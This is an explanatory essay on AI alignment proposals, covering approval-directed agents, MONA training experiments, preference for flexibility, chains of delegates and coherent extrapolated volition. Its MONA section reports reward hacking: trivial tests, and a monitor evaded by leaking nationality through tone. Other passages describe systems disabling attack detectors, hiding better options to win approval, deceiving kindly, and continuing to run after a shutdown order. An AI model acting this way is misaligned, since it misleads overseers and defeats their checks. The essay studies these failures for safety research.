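The rule doesn't specify how Hugh should choose his ratings, and one natural way of doing so can make Arthur risk disaster to avoid a detour. Suppose Arthur can drive across a bridge or take a detour. It thinks that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, a needless detour gets the same rating as driving into the river. Arthur will cross, because crossing has a 99% chance of being the best action.

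One of Christiano's remedies is for Hugh to rate each result by how good or bad it would be. Suppose a safe crossing gets 1 and a collapse gets 0, while a detour gets 1 if the bridge would have collapsed and 0.995 otherwise. The detour now has a higher expected rating than crossing.

| How Hugh rates | Action | Rating if the bridge is sound (99%) | Rating if it would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
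|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the rest | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the rest | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By how good the result is | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| By how good the result is | Detour | 0.995 | 1 | 0.99505 |

The detour's expected rating is only slightly higher than that of crossing. If Hugh rated a needless detour at 0.98, the detour's expected rating would drop to 0.9802 and Arthur would cross. Hugh therefore has to judge how bad a wasted half hour is compared with a collapse, just as the councillors needed to know how much their three outcomes differed in value.

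The other remedy is for Hugh to judge the action by what Arthur knew. He would mark Arthur down for crossing a sound bridge if Arthur couldn't have been sure it was sound. Christiano recommends using both remedies and notes that they work better if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. That condition may be hard to meet when the original problem is the approver's lack of understanding.

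Developers who train on comparisons can run into the same problem. A well-informed person comparing the two routes would prefer crossing 99 times in 100. If the developers record only which option won, the data won't distinguish the hundredth comparison, in which a car ends up in the river, from any other loss.

### What the approver has to know

In *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year later, Christiano explains why he thinks actions are much easier to judge than outcomes. To define the right goal for a very capable system, people would have to evaluate entire futures that may last billions of years and contain societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Judging one of the system's actions well enough to guide it only requires people to know everything the system knows.

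Suppose a system has to pick one of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Its evidence gives box A a 70% chance of being the right one. A person with the same evidence, and at least as long to think, would also favour A, so a system that predicts this person's approval will pick A. The diamond may turn out to be in B, but A was still the best choice given the evidence. The person only needed to know as much as the system did, not where the diamond was.

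The same reasoning answers some of the more extreme worries about advanced AI. A system might calculate that it could learn its user's wishes perfectly by taking the user's brain apart, but it wouldn't need much insight to predict that the user would object. If the user has firmly told it to shut down, it should predict a low rating for continuing to run, even if it calculates that it would be more useful switched on.

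Approvers would still have to know everything the system knows, which is a lot to ask. The system may have simulated ten thousand winters by the time it proposes step 212, while the retired teacher has lived through about seventy. Christiano hopes other AI systems will help approvers catch up, but he calls it a big open question whether a person can learn enough in, say, a week.

### From a chess move to a fulfilling life

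Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with systems that do what the user would tell them to do and systems that work out what the user would want them to do next. He called all three act-based agents because they depend on the user's preferences about what happens in the short term.

Christiano illustrated the range of preferences with a game of chess. A player may think that castling is the best move, want to keep a bishop, want to win the game, want people to respect the research team that built the chess program, and want to live a fulfilling life. Each of these is broader than the one before, and some preferences are narrower than the one about castling, such as those about the steps of reasoning that lead to a move. He admitted that he did not know exactly what changes along this range, or at which point mistakes become dangerous.

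A preference about the next move can be a snap judgement or the result of reflection. A forum comment, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, explains the difference using AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. AlphaZero's neural network quickly produces a candidate move, and the program then searches through possible continuations before choosing a move. The chosen move is like a short-term preference after reflection. The council would give a snap judgement if asked on Tuesday night whether to buy the first house, but its answer after the councillors had talked to the family and seen the accounts would be closer to a considered preference.

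But AlphaZero evaluates a move by looking further ahead. Castling is a good move only if it helps to win, and buying the first house is a good step only if starting to empty the low bank will leave the town better off. A question about a single action is easier to state, but a good answer still depends on whether the whole plan is good.

This is why Christiano concedes that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, who need to be roughly the intellectual peers of the systems they use. He thinks this is less demanding than it sounds, because people can take several days to check a decision the system made in seconds, use other AI systems, and delegate the job to people they trust. A town could do all of that for the dozen largest decisions in a flood plan, but it couldn't spend several days on each of 600 decisions.

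Single approvals can also add up to something nobody would have approved, as when the two swaps left the council with a worse version of its original plan.

### Can a system predict approval safely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that a system might learn the wrong rule from Hugh's ratings. It might infer that Hugh approves of whatever maximises expected utility, get the values slightly wrong, and predict that he would approve of something that kills him. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, since people don't generally approve of actions that would kill them, and that a capable system ought to recognise it as bad or at least doubtful.

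Yudkowsky answered that a mistake can be obvious to a person without being obvious to a system that has learned from examples. He imagined ten barrels that only the person can see into. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person calls out "red". The system sensibly predicts "red" for the tenth barrel too, given its evidence, but the balls in it are white, and the person would find the mistake ridiculous. This is a good argument for asking real people some questions, especially about actions unlike any they have judged before.

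A series of predictions can also be disastrous even when each one is reasonable. Suppose that at each of 100 steps there is a 5% chance that some councillor would ask about the next village. At every step, the best guess is that nobody would. But if the chances are independent, the probability that nobody would ask at any of the 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A system that acts on its best guess each time will carry out all 100 steps without facing the question, even though some councillor would almost certainly have asked it at one of them.

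Christiano thought that errors in predicting people would mostly lead to ordinary mistakes and would not turn the system against its user. Earlier in the same exchange, he suggested that a system could learn to recognise instructions that had even a 1% chance of drawing a strong objection from a person. Such a system would catch the question about the village, but if it stopped for every such instruction, it would interrupt the council much more often.

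Ryan Carey granted that an action may well be safe if it is close to what people normally do. But he worried that a system searching for the highest predicted rating won't stay close to normal actions, and may choose a strange one that scores well only because the prediction is wrong. Whole plans raise the same problem. Asking about smaller pieces gives the system fewer options to search, but it can still find one whose predicted rating is wrongly high.

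Vanessa Kosoy was more worried about the approver. She argued that humans are so unreliable that optimising their short-term preferences is like letting an ape at the control panel for nuclear missiles. She also suspected that a system seeking approval could produce an extremely contagious idea that people would accept without being any better off, although she thought it would have less reason to seize power than a system with goals in the outside world. In her view, a plan is bad because of its consequences, regardless of who approved it. Christiano agreed that consequences are mostly what counts and replied that people approve of plans whose consequences they like. That works for the consequences they can foresee, but those may not be the important ones in the case of the low bank.

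### Actions that work for no known reason

Suppose the system has studied records from hundreds of rivers and found that opening a certain kind of sluice two days before heavy rain reduces flooding, but neither the system nor any engineer can explain why. If the council approves only what it understands, it gives up this benefit. The council may be able to accept that loss once, but a company that refuses every such action will lose business to one that doesn't. Christiano treats this as a serious objection to approving only what people understand, because he expects competition to push developers towards whatever performs best.

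The council could decide that a good record is explanation enough. Doctors reasonably prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. But Christiano points out a danger: the system may have information about the record that the approver lacks. His example is a system that protects a computer network and earns a reward whenever the owner sees no sign of an attack. It can earn the reward and keep a spotless record either by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have detected them.

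Showing the approver all the data doesn't necessarily help, since training may have taught the system patterns that a person reading the same data would never find. It helps more to keep the record where the system can't alter it. If the council reads the water level from its own gauge, and opens the sluice before some storms but not others, it can learn that the sluice works without learning why. This method suits sluices, but it can't test the effect of demolishing 200 houses, because the council can't demolish them before some storms and restore them before others.

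### Approving how the system thinks

Arthur needs to do a lot of computation to predict Hugh's ratings, and that computation could itself become goal-directed. If Arthur searches for the actions Hugh would rate highest, it may find ones that Hugh overrates because he misunderstands them. Christiano had three main concerns about approval-directed agents. He thought the most important one to investigate was probably whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. The others were whether such a system would be as useful as a goal-directed one, and whether examples alone could teach it what approval means.

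His proposed solution is internal approval-direction. Arthur would choose its internal steps, such as which calculation to run next, by the same rule it uses to choose its actions. Hugh would not approve of Arthur searching for gaps in Hugh's understanding, so Arthur would not do it.

The rule can't apply to every operation a computer performs, because predicting Hugh's opinion of each one would take more operations. At some level the machine simply follows instructions, and Christiano answers that people can choose instructions that lead to behaviour they approve of. One reader objected that this moves Hugh's mistakes to a lower level without removing them. Standard training methods are another obstacle, because they adjust a network's inner workings in whatever way improves the output, and nobody reviews those workings. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano describes such methods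 as a crude way of scoring each internal decision, and acknowledges that if they are too crude, the system may end up organised around getting a good final rating.

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) returns to the idea but rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the training scheme that Christiano went on to develop for it. Byrnes builds on Abram Demski's 2018 distinction between a system that wants high ratings from Hugh in the future and one that judges its plans by Hugh's current standards. The first system has a reason to deceive Hugh, because he will give it high ratings once deceived, while the second has no such reason, because Hugh as he is today would hate the plan to deceive him.

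Demski had raised two problems with this. The first is that no real person could make enough judgements. People consider several plans a second on an ordinary day, so Byrnes estimates that useful AI systems would need billions or trillions of judgements. The systems would have to consult a learned imitation of Hugh, which might differ from the real one. The second is that some plans would make no sense to Hugh or his imitation. Byrnes's made-up example is a proposal to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", on which Hugh could have no opinion worth imitating.

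Byrnes offers some evidence that minds can work this way. People who take pride in being honest often do so because someone they admire values honesty. They would love that person's approval but wouldn't lie to get it, even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they can imagine what the person would think of the lie. This doesn't show that anyone can build the same motivation into an AI system, and Byrnes says he has no plan for doing so.

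### Training a system to look only one step ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns Christiano's idea into a training method and tests it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, meaning short-sighted training with a far-sighted approver.

Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Ordinary methods count the rewards that an action leads to later as well as the reward it earns at once. If s is the current situation and a is the action, training favours the action with the highest value of

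r(s, a) + expected later rewards

This is how systems discover strategies that nobody taught them. It is also how they learn what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward for something its developers don't want by combining two or more steps that wouldn't have earned it separately. MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgement made in advance:

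rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval, the approver's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Any foresight that training rewards must now come from the approver. A step that is useful only as preparation for a scheme the approver doesn't understand earns no approval, and the reward the scheme would bring later never counts towards that step.

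Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this with a causal diagram. A system has an incentive to control something if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its training. Under ordinary training, such chains run through every later situation and reward. Under MONA, they run only through the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval, so the system still has an incentive to mislead the approver about the step being approved. The proof also covers only incentives, so a system could still stumble on a harmful scheme or pursue one because of something it learned elsewhere.

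In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the first model was writing the same easy test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. A model trained with MONA got lower scores in training, but its programs did better on hidden tests.

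In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that income and expenses indicated the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher than that. A monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries, but they conveyed nationality through their tone. For example, one Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the model praised a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, the model warned of very little disposable income. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality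 didn't affect its decisions.

The third was a game on a four-by-four grid, in which the player should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but a player who blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's released data that a neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and played as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and played as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started one network with a strategy of always cheating, and MONA trained it to stop.

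These results are good evidence that a system stops learning multi-step schemes when later rewards stop counting. They are weaker evidence about approval, because no person approved anything in any of the three experiments. In the game, the approval came from a program that already knew the perfect strategy. In the loan task, the researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed, which suggests that the approval had very little effect in that task.

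Without approval, a system in the game that looked only one step ahead couldn't learn to push the box into the hole. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, they could restore good play by letting the system look a few steps further ahead, but if it looked too far ahead, it learned to block the camera.

### Keeping results out of the approval

An approval step can fail if the approver sees what happens next, though designers will be tempted to allow this. Farquhar and colleagues tried it in the loan task by giving each summary to a separate model that never changed, having it decide on the loan, and using the result as the approval. The model in training learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, the separate model picked up the hints, and the cheating returned.

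The researchers therefore rank ways of producing approval partly by how much each one depends on results. In the most cautious one, approvers ask whether the step would help if they had to finish the task themselves, which rules out anything they couldn't complete on their own. Approvers can instead estimate how useful the step will be to the system, without watching what the system does next. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases.

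Approvers could also consult a better predictor, such as a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. But traders might spot the hidden clue in a loan summary and correctly bet on a high score, and the approver would then reward the cheating without knowing it. Simulating the rest of the task is even riskier, and carrying out the whole task for real and rewarding whatever scores best is the same as ordinary training.

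This advice applies to training, where a system makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever scored highest. A council should still look at a flood simulation before it votes, because looking at one simulation involves no such selection. The advice would apply if the system drafted thousands of versions of the plan and kept the one whose simulation the councillors liked most.

### What the approver's foresight costs

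A system trained with MONA can do more than copy people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible action, the trained system will do at least as well as the expert, and may do better. With perfect approval, it would find the best possible strategy.

Real approvers will miss some of the best moves. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn such a move, because no approver would have seen the point of it. Go has an unambiguous score, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the score may be wrong, a baffling action that scores highly could be brilliant or could be a way of cheating, such as blocking a camera, and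 the approver may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose mistakes people could no longer detect. They advised against using it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

It is still unclear how much an imperfect approver would reduce performance. Heath replaced the perfect approver in the grid game with simple statistical models trained on examples to tell intended play from cheating. In the best run, the system never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. A system that can hardly get one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the camera trick, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the approver prevented it. With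 more training, the system might have learned to play as intended or to cheat.

Developers also have to decide how large each step should be, because MONA does not prevent harmful actions that fit within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the approver can accurately evaluate, but small enough that no step could do unacceptable damage.

Working this way, the flood council would not need to compare two versions of the town in thirty years' time, but it would still have to judge whether each step helps. The councillors can form a sensible view on whether to buy the first house, especially if the family wants to sell. Step 212 is much harder to judge alone, because it is tied to the house purchases and the insurance. The council would have to consider all three together, which is most of the plan. Any part of the plan that is small enough for the councillors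 to evaluate may be too small to make sense on its own.

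## Asking which options to keep open and who should decide

A councillor who can't say whether the buyout plan is good may still be sure that the town should be able to change course in ten years, and that the river engineer should have more say over the pumps than the shopkeepers. The councillor can hold both opinions without understanding step 212. This is the best reason to think that people can hold useful preferences about plans they don't understand.

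Suppose the system adds a third proposal, the waiting plan. The town pays the 200 households a fee for the right to buy their houses at an agreed price any time in the next ten years. Meanwhile it repairs the existing walls and does little else. In year ten it can still choose between the buyout and the higher walls.

### What it is worth to choose later

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose in two stages. They first choose a menu, or set of options, and later pick one option from it. For example, someone who books a restaurant months ahead is choosing the menu they will order from on the night.

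Kreps places three conditions on how a person ranks menus. The person can compare any two menus, and does so consistently. Adding options never makes a menu worse. And if adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one brings no benefit either. Someone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if they had a list of tastes they might have later, and valued each menu by the best item in it under each taste:

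V(menu) = Σ over future tastes s of the highest U(b, s) among the options b on the menu

Here U(b, s) is how much the person would value option b if they turned out to have taste s. If the tastes are equally likely, dividing the sum by the number of tastes gives an average.

Suppose the townspeople of year ten are equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about the old neighbourhood. The buyout, x, is worth 10 to them in the first case and 0 in the second. The higher walls, y, are worth 0 in the first case and 10 in the second. Committing to the buyout now gives the menu {x}, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The waiting plan gives the menu {x, y}, which is worth 10 because the town can choose the right option in either case. Keeping the choice open is worth up to 5 points.

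People who already know which item they will pick gain nothing from a larger menu. Kreps argues that wanting the larger menu shows that a person is unsure what they will want later. Adding options helps only if somebody might later prefer one of them, so fifty wall heights are no better than one if nobody will ever prefer any of the others.

The first condition is hard to meet for the councillor who can't rank the buyout against the walls, because {x} and {y} are menus too. Kraus and Sagi develop a theory of flexibility for people who cannot completely order their future decisions. But this councillor doesn't need such a theory to prefer the waiting plan. If waiting has no drawbacks, having both options is at least as good as having either one alone.

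The formula is also correct only if whoever chooses in year ten chooses well. Suppose the later decider picks the better option with probability q. The menu {x, y} is then worth 10q, which is 7 points if the decider is right 70% of the time and 5 points, the same as committing today, if the decider does no better than a coin toss. If waiting loses 2 points, it is better than committing today only when q is above 0.7. So the value of keeping options open depends on who will choose between them, and the councillors can have a sensible view about that even if they have no idea which plan is better. They may have good reason to think that a council with ten more years of river readings would be more likely to find out.

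### Surprises that nobody can name

The doctors in Panama who put bowls of water under the beds could not have listed mosquito breeding as a risk, but they could have said that they might come to regret the bowls for some reason. *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (Kreps, 1992) reinterprets the earlier result so that the person lists only the ways they might later feel about the options, rather than what might happen in the world. On this reading, a council that has never thought about the next village can still value being able to reverse the pump rule.

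However, very different lists of future tastes can produce the same ranking of menus. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives an example with three options, which we can take to be the walls, the buyout and a reservoir upstream.

| Option | First list: A | B | C | Second list: D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
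| Buyout | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reservoir | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each column is a taste that the town might have later. On both lists, any two options score 5 and all three score 6, while a single option scores 4 on the first list and 3 on the second. Both lists therefore describe somebody who always prefers more options. Yet under each taste on the first list, the town has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two, while under each taste on the second it ranks all three. Nobody could therefore work out the council's worries from its wish for more options.

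Dekel and colleagues solve this by allowing menus to include lotteries. For example, a menu might have two items, the walls and a coin toss between the buyout and the reservoir. Adding a coin toss between the walls and the buyout leaves the score at 5 on the first list but raises it from 4.5 to 5 on the second. Whether the person wants the extra item therefore shows which list fits. With enough such questions, essentially one set of future tastes explains the answers, provided that each taste follows expected utility theory.

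The result shows that a wish to keep options open can have definite content even when the person can't describe the events behind it, though nobody is going to ask a town council to consider coin tosses between reservoirs. Dekel and colleagues are careful about how far this goes. If a councillor really has in mind every way they might later feel, it is doubtful that anything important is unforeseen. If the formula merely describes the behaviour of someone who can't imagine the future, a system should not treat the tastes it implies as forecasts.

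A more practical way to find out whether a person suspects that they are missing something is to let them choose between leaving instructions now and paying to decide later. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, describes Hal, who will get a new phone in six months and must tell his mother today what to buy. If Hal is only unsure about prices, he can leave instructions to buy one phone if it costs less than another, and otherwise to buy the other. If he suspects that there is a phone he has never heard of, he can't name it in his instructions, so he would rather pay to wait than leave any.

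The council could try the same exercise. It writes its best set of instructions, such as "buy the houses if the river tops the gauge twice in five years, and otherwise build the walls", and names the payment it would need before agreeing to be bound by them. Someone then draws a sum at random. If the sum is at least the council's figure, the council receives the sum and the instructions become binding. If it is lower, the council keeps its freedom to decide later. The council can't gain by exaggerating, because its figure affects only whether it is bound, not how much it receives. In Piermont's theory, a person who is aware of all the options would always commit to some plan without payment, so a refusal to do so is a sign that they know their awareness is incomplete. The questioner never has to mention the missing possibility, so the exercise doesn't make the council aware of it.

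### Costly options and options that aren't there

Extra options can do harm, which is why Dekel and colleagues drop Kreps's condition that they never do. An option can weaken a commitment. If everyone knows that the town might still build higher walls, developers have less reason to stop building on the low bank. An option to wait can also tempt a council facing an election to leave the decision to the next council. A long menu is harder to think about, which makes things harder for people who are already struggling. And the river may flood in year four, before the council has decided.

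A larger difficulty is knowing which plan keeps the options open. The wall plan could rule out a later buyout, even though it seems flexible because the houses stay where they are. If people feel safe behind the new walls and build another 300 houses there, no later council will be able to afford to buy them out. The buyout is final for the neighbourhood, but the town would own the land and could build a wall or a reservoir on it whenever it liked. An approver who can't trace a plan's consequences may therefore misjudge its flexibility too.

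Which options the plan keeps open is still an easier question than whether the plan is good. The council can ask what a later council could undo, until what date and at what price, and pay an outside surveyor to check the answers, without having to weigh the park against the old streets.

People can also misjudge what they will want. Ahn and Sarver compare the menus a person chooses with the person's later choices from those menus. They identify when the person correctly anticipated their future tastes and when they completely overlooked some of them. The comparison needs a record of later choices, so it suits someone who approves similar plans every month better than a council that demolishes a neighbourhood once.

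Finally, whoever proposes a plan may have a reason to hide good options. In another of Piermont's examples, Hal's mother wants to hire him to write a program. She knows of a programming language that would suit the job better than the ones he knows, and using it would benefit them both. But hearing about it would remind Hal how much he doesn't know, and he might keep his summer free in case something better came along. So she doesn't mention it. An AI system trained to get its plans approved could learn to leave out an improvement for the same reason.

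### Handing over one day at a time

A preference about who decides can be useful for much more than choosing between an engineer and two shopkeepers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) mostly discuss how to get an AI model to report truthfully what it knows. In an appendix, they ask how people could steer a very capable system if it did answer plain questions truthfully.

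They think asking it "How good are the consequences of this plan?" would not be enough. The distant results may involve things people today have no concepts for, in which case even a truthful answer would mean nothing to them. Under their alternative, nobody has to judge the distant future until they are equipped to.

1. The person judges only what happens to them over the next 24 hours, and whom they would trust to decide after that. The usual choice is themselves tomorrow, though it could be somebody wiser. This assumes that plain facts, such as whether tomorrow's self has eaten and slept, are enough to tell a trustworthy successor from a bad one.
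2. From all the possible futures that the system is considering, the person picks their favourite successor, or a favourite mix of possible successors. This assumes that the system can keep people safe, so that there is a good candidate to pick, and that it can say what would happen to that candidate under each action.
3. The successor picks a successor in the same way, and so on many times over. This assumes that people can recognise someone slightly wiser than themselves, and that their errors don't build up.
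4. After a long run of handovers, the last delegate understands enough to judge the far future, and the system takes the action it expects that delegate to like. This assumes that people really do grow wiser along the way, and that the first person should accept the last one's verdict.

Suppose the system is deciding whether to lock a door. If it does, the person's future self will have had dinner by tomorrow. If it doesn't, that self will have missed a meal. The person would rather hand decisions over to the self who has eaten, and they can prefer this without knowing anything about the long-run effects of locked doors.

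The system has to act now, before the chain of delegates has run its course, so it relies on a prediction of what they would say. It can hardly predict the moral opinions of people centuries from now, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because it can be fairly sure that those people won't want to find themselves dead or powerless. The delegates would therefore recommend something close to a preference for flexibility. For now, the system should keep people safe, gather resources and influence that they can use for many purposes, and let them work out what they want.

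The proposal depends on keeping people safe with few enough resources that a system doing so can compete with systems that don't. It also requires people to be content with a future in which AI systems handle the basics and leave the larger questions for later. Christiano and colleagues present the proposal as a rough sketch that may not be desirable as it stands.

Philosophers and AI researchers call this kind of approach indirect normativity. It defines an AI system's values in terms of something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of writing the values down (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano (2012) offered an early mathematical version in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He said it was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

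### What humanity would want

The best-known proposal of this type, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), is older and more ambitious. It starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does the same for the whole of humanity, on every question. A superintelligent system would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point, which could be replaced if humanity's extrapolated wishes were for something else.

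He names three ways the answer can be unreliable. *Spread* means the extrapolation could have many different results. *Muddle* means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when Fred would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred agrees as soon as someone tells him about the box if the distance is short, but finds his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible if it is long.

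Yudkowsky suggests treating distant wishes differently depending on whether they are for something or against it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By the end of the essay he doubted whether to build such rules in from the start, but this one would suit an approval step. A credible prediction that a later council would be horrified by the demolition is enough to justify delaying it, but a prediction that the council would be delighted, for reasons no one alive can understand, shouldn't be enough to go ahead.

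CEV and the chain of delegates both define the right plan as the one that wiser people would choose. Under CEV, the system works out how everyone's minds would develop and then looks for agreement. In the chain, people choose each successor by comparing ordinary facts about a single day, and one person or one council can do this without the rest of humanity. The chain relies on leaving options open throughout, while CEV is supposed to do so where humanity's course is unpredictable.

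Recent critics mostly object that CEV is too ambitious. *Position* (2026) argues that the target means nothing until the whole extrapolation problem is solved, and that a system following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity approved of kind deceptions. The paper recommends starting with requirements such as accuracy and honesty, some of which people can check today. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to picture humanity as having a hidden common goal for AI to discover. Yudkowsky himself has become cautious, and in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* he reserves the idea for builders who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced system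 with a complicated target.

The chain avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require agreement across humanity or a large extrapolation at any single step. But its many small steps still have to lead to a good outcome.

### Eleven thousand handovers

Thirty years of daily handovers make about 11,000 links. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong and never being corrected, and the failures are independent, the probability that none fails this way is 0.9999¹¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in three.

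Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life is already a chain of this kind. Everybody makes choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow, and trusts that person to carry on sensibly. If this can't lead to good conclusions, the problem existed long before AI. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the chain introduces a new risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The comparison also leaves out that in ordinary life nobody searches through thousands of possible future selves for the one who looks best today. Picking the best-looking candidate from so many makes it more likely that the chosen one has hidden faults. Christiano and colleagues note that someone who fears this may prefer to hand over to a mix of candidates.

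The system doing the searching can also shape the successors. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advert, designed by a brilliant marketer who cares only about making paperclips. Five years after seeing it, a person decides to devote their life to paperclips. No step in the chain looks wrong, because the person was fed, rested and free to think throughout.

Their proposed defence doesn't require anyone to spot the manipulation. Suppose the person had no strong opinion about which of 1,000 equally harmless-looking adverts to watch, and for 999 of those choices, their later self would think a world full of paperclips is a terrible idea. Averaging over all the later selves would expose the one that disagrees. To stop the system from making people easy to please, they would also have the people in one possible future judge a different one. A system that drugged the town into contentment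 would gain nothing, because people it hadn't drugged would do the judging.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate a weakness of averaging with an example about air. Suppose that most mixtures of gases would drive people mad, too gradually for an observer to notice. If the system considers many mixtures, most later selves will be mad, and their opinions will outweigh those of the few who breathed normal air. The suggested repair is to give more weight to conditions like those in which people have always lived. This works for air but helps less when a rare but excellent argument changes a person's views, because the later self who heard it would also be in the minority. The method also requires the system to report what would have happened if people had seen adverts that were never shown. Christiano and colleagues expect that this may remain an open problem even after systems report truthfully.

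### Whose standards count

Suppose a shopkeeper on the council says today that, after a ruinous flood, the town should save its money for the next flood. The system has studied other towns and predicts that, after such a flood, this shopkeeper would want to spend everything on reopening the high street. A thirty-year plan has to provide for such a flood, and it isn't clear which of the two preferences the plan should follow.

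The predicted preference belongs to a future person who may never exist, and it depends on what happens to them in the meantime. A shopkeeper ruined by a freak storm might want different things from one ruined because the insurance paid out based on the gauge reading instead of the damage, and the system's own plan affects which of these happens. Following predicted preferences therefore lets the system influence the standard by which people will judge it. Following the shopkeeper's current preference avoids this, but the shopkeeper could later reasonably resent being bound by an opinion they formed before the damage and would no longer hold.

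The same conflict arises with experiences that change what a person cares about, such as emigrating or becoming a parent. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew proposes that people facing such choices treat themselves as a group of selves with different values and decide on the group's behalf. This gives both shopkeepers a say, but somebody still has to decide how much weight each one gets.

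Under the chain of delegates, the later self decides, provided each earlier self approved of the next. This rules out a successor whom the system produced by frightening or starving the previous one, but it doesn't guarantee that the first self would approve of the last. A shopkeeper could endorse every daily change for thirty years and end up with views they would have found appalling at the start. Approval at every step is compatible with corruption, but also with moral growth, since people have often been appalled by ideas that their grandchildren rightly took for granted.

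Sometimes the council can avoid the question. Both shopkeepers would rather not have the ruinous flood, so if a plan prevents it, nobody has to argue about the money. The council can't avoid the question with the low bank, because whichever plan it chooses, the townspeople will grow used to what it did.

### What years of thinking do to a person

Christiano had wanted Hugh to think for only a few hours, so that he would remain himself. The chain gives people as long as they like, and they can change a lot in that time. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano worries that people trying to work out what they want are usually also competing with each other. Competition turns them into the kind of people who win, and rewards ideas for spreading well instead of for being right.

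Christiano proposes letting AI systems compete on their owners' behalf. The systems would earn money and protect their owners, who could reflect in peace and decide later what to do with the proceeds. He concedes that this won't deal with persuasion, for which he has no clean solution. People need to talk to each other to think well, and the same conversations give them the chance to manipulate each other.

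Wei Dai, who has written about these problems for years, suspects the peace itself could be harmful. In a comment on the essay, he suggests people may have learned to reason as well as they do only because societies that reasoned badly were outcompeted. Without that pressure, standards of argument could change the way clothing fashions do. Christiano agrees that competition is a useful check on people's thinking and finds losing it frightening, but he sees little evidence that whole societies get permanently stuck.

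Dai guessed that people will lose easily more than 50% of the future's potential value by deliberating badly. Christiano guessed that they will lose 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% from mistakes that are harder to avoid. Nobody has data that would settle the matter.

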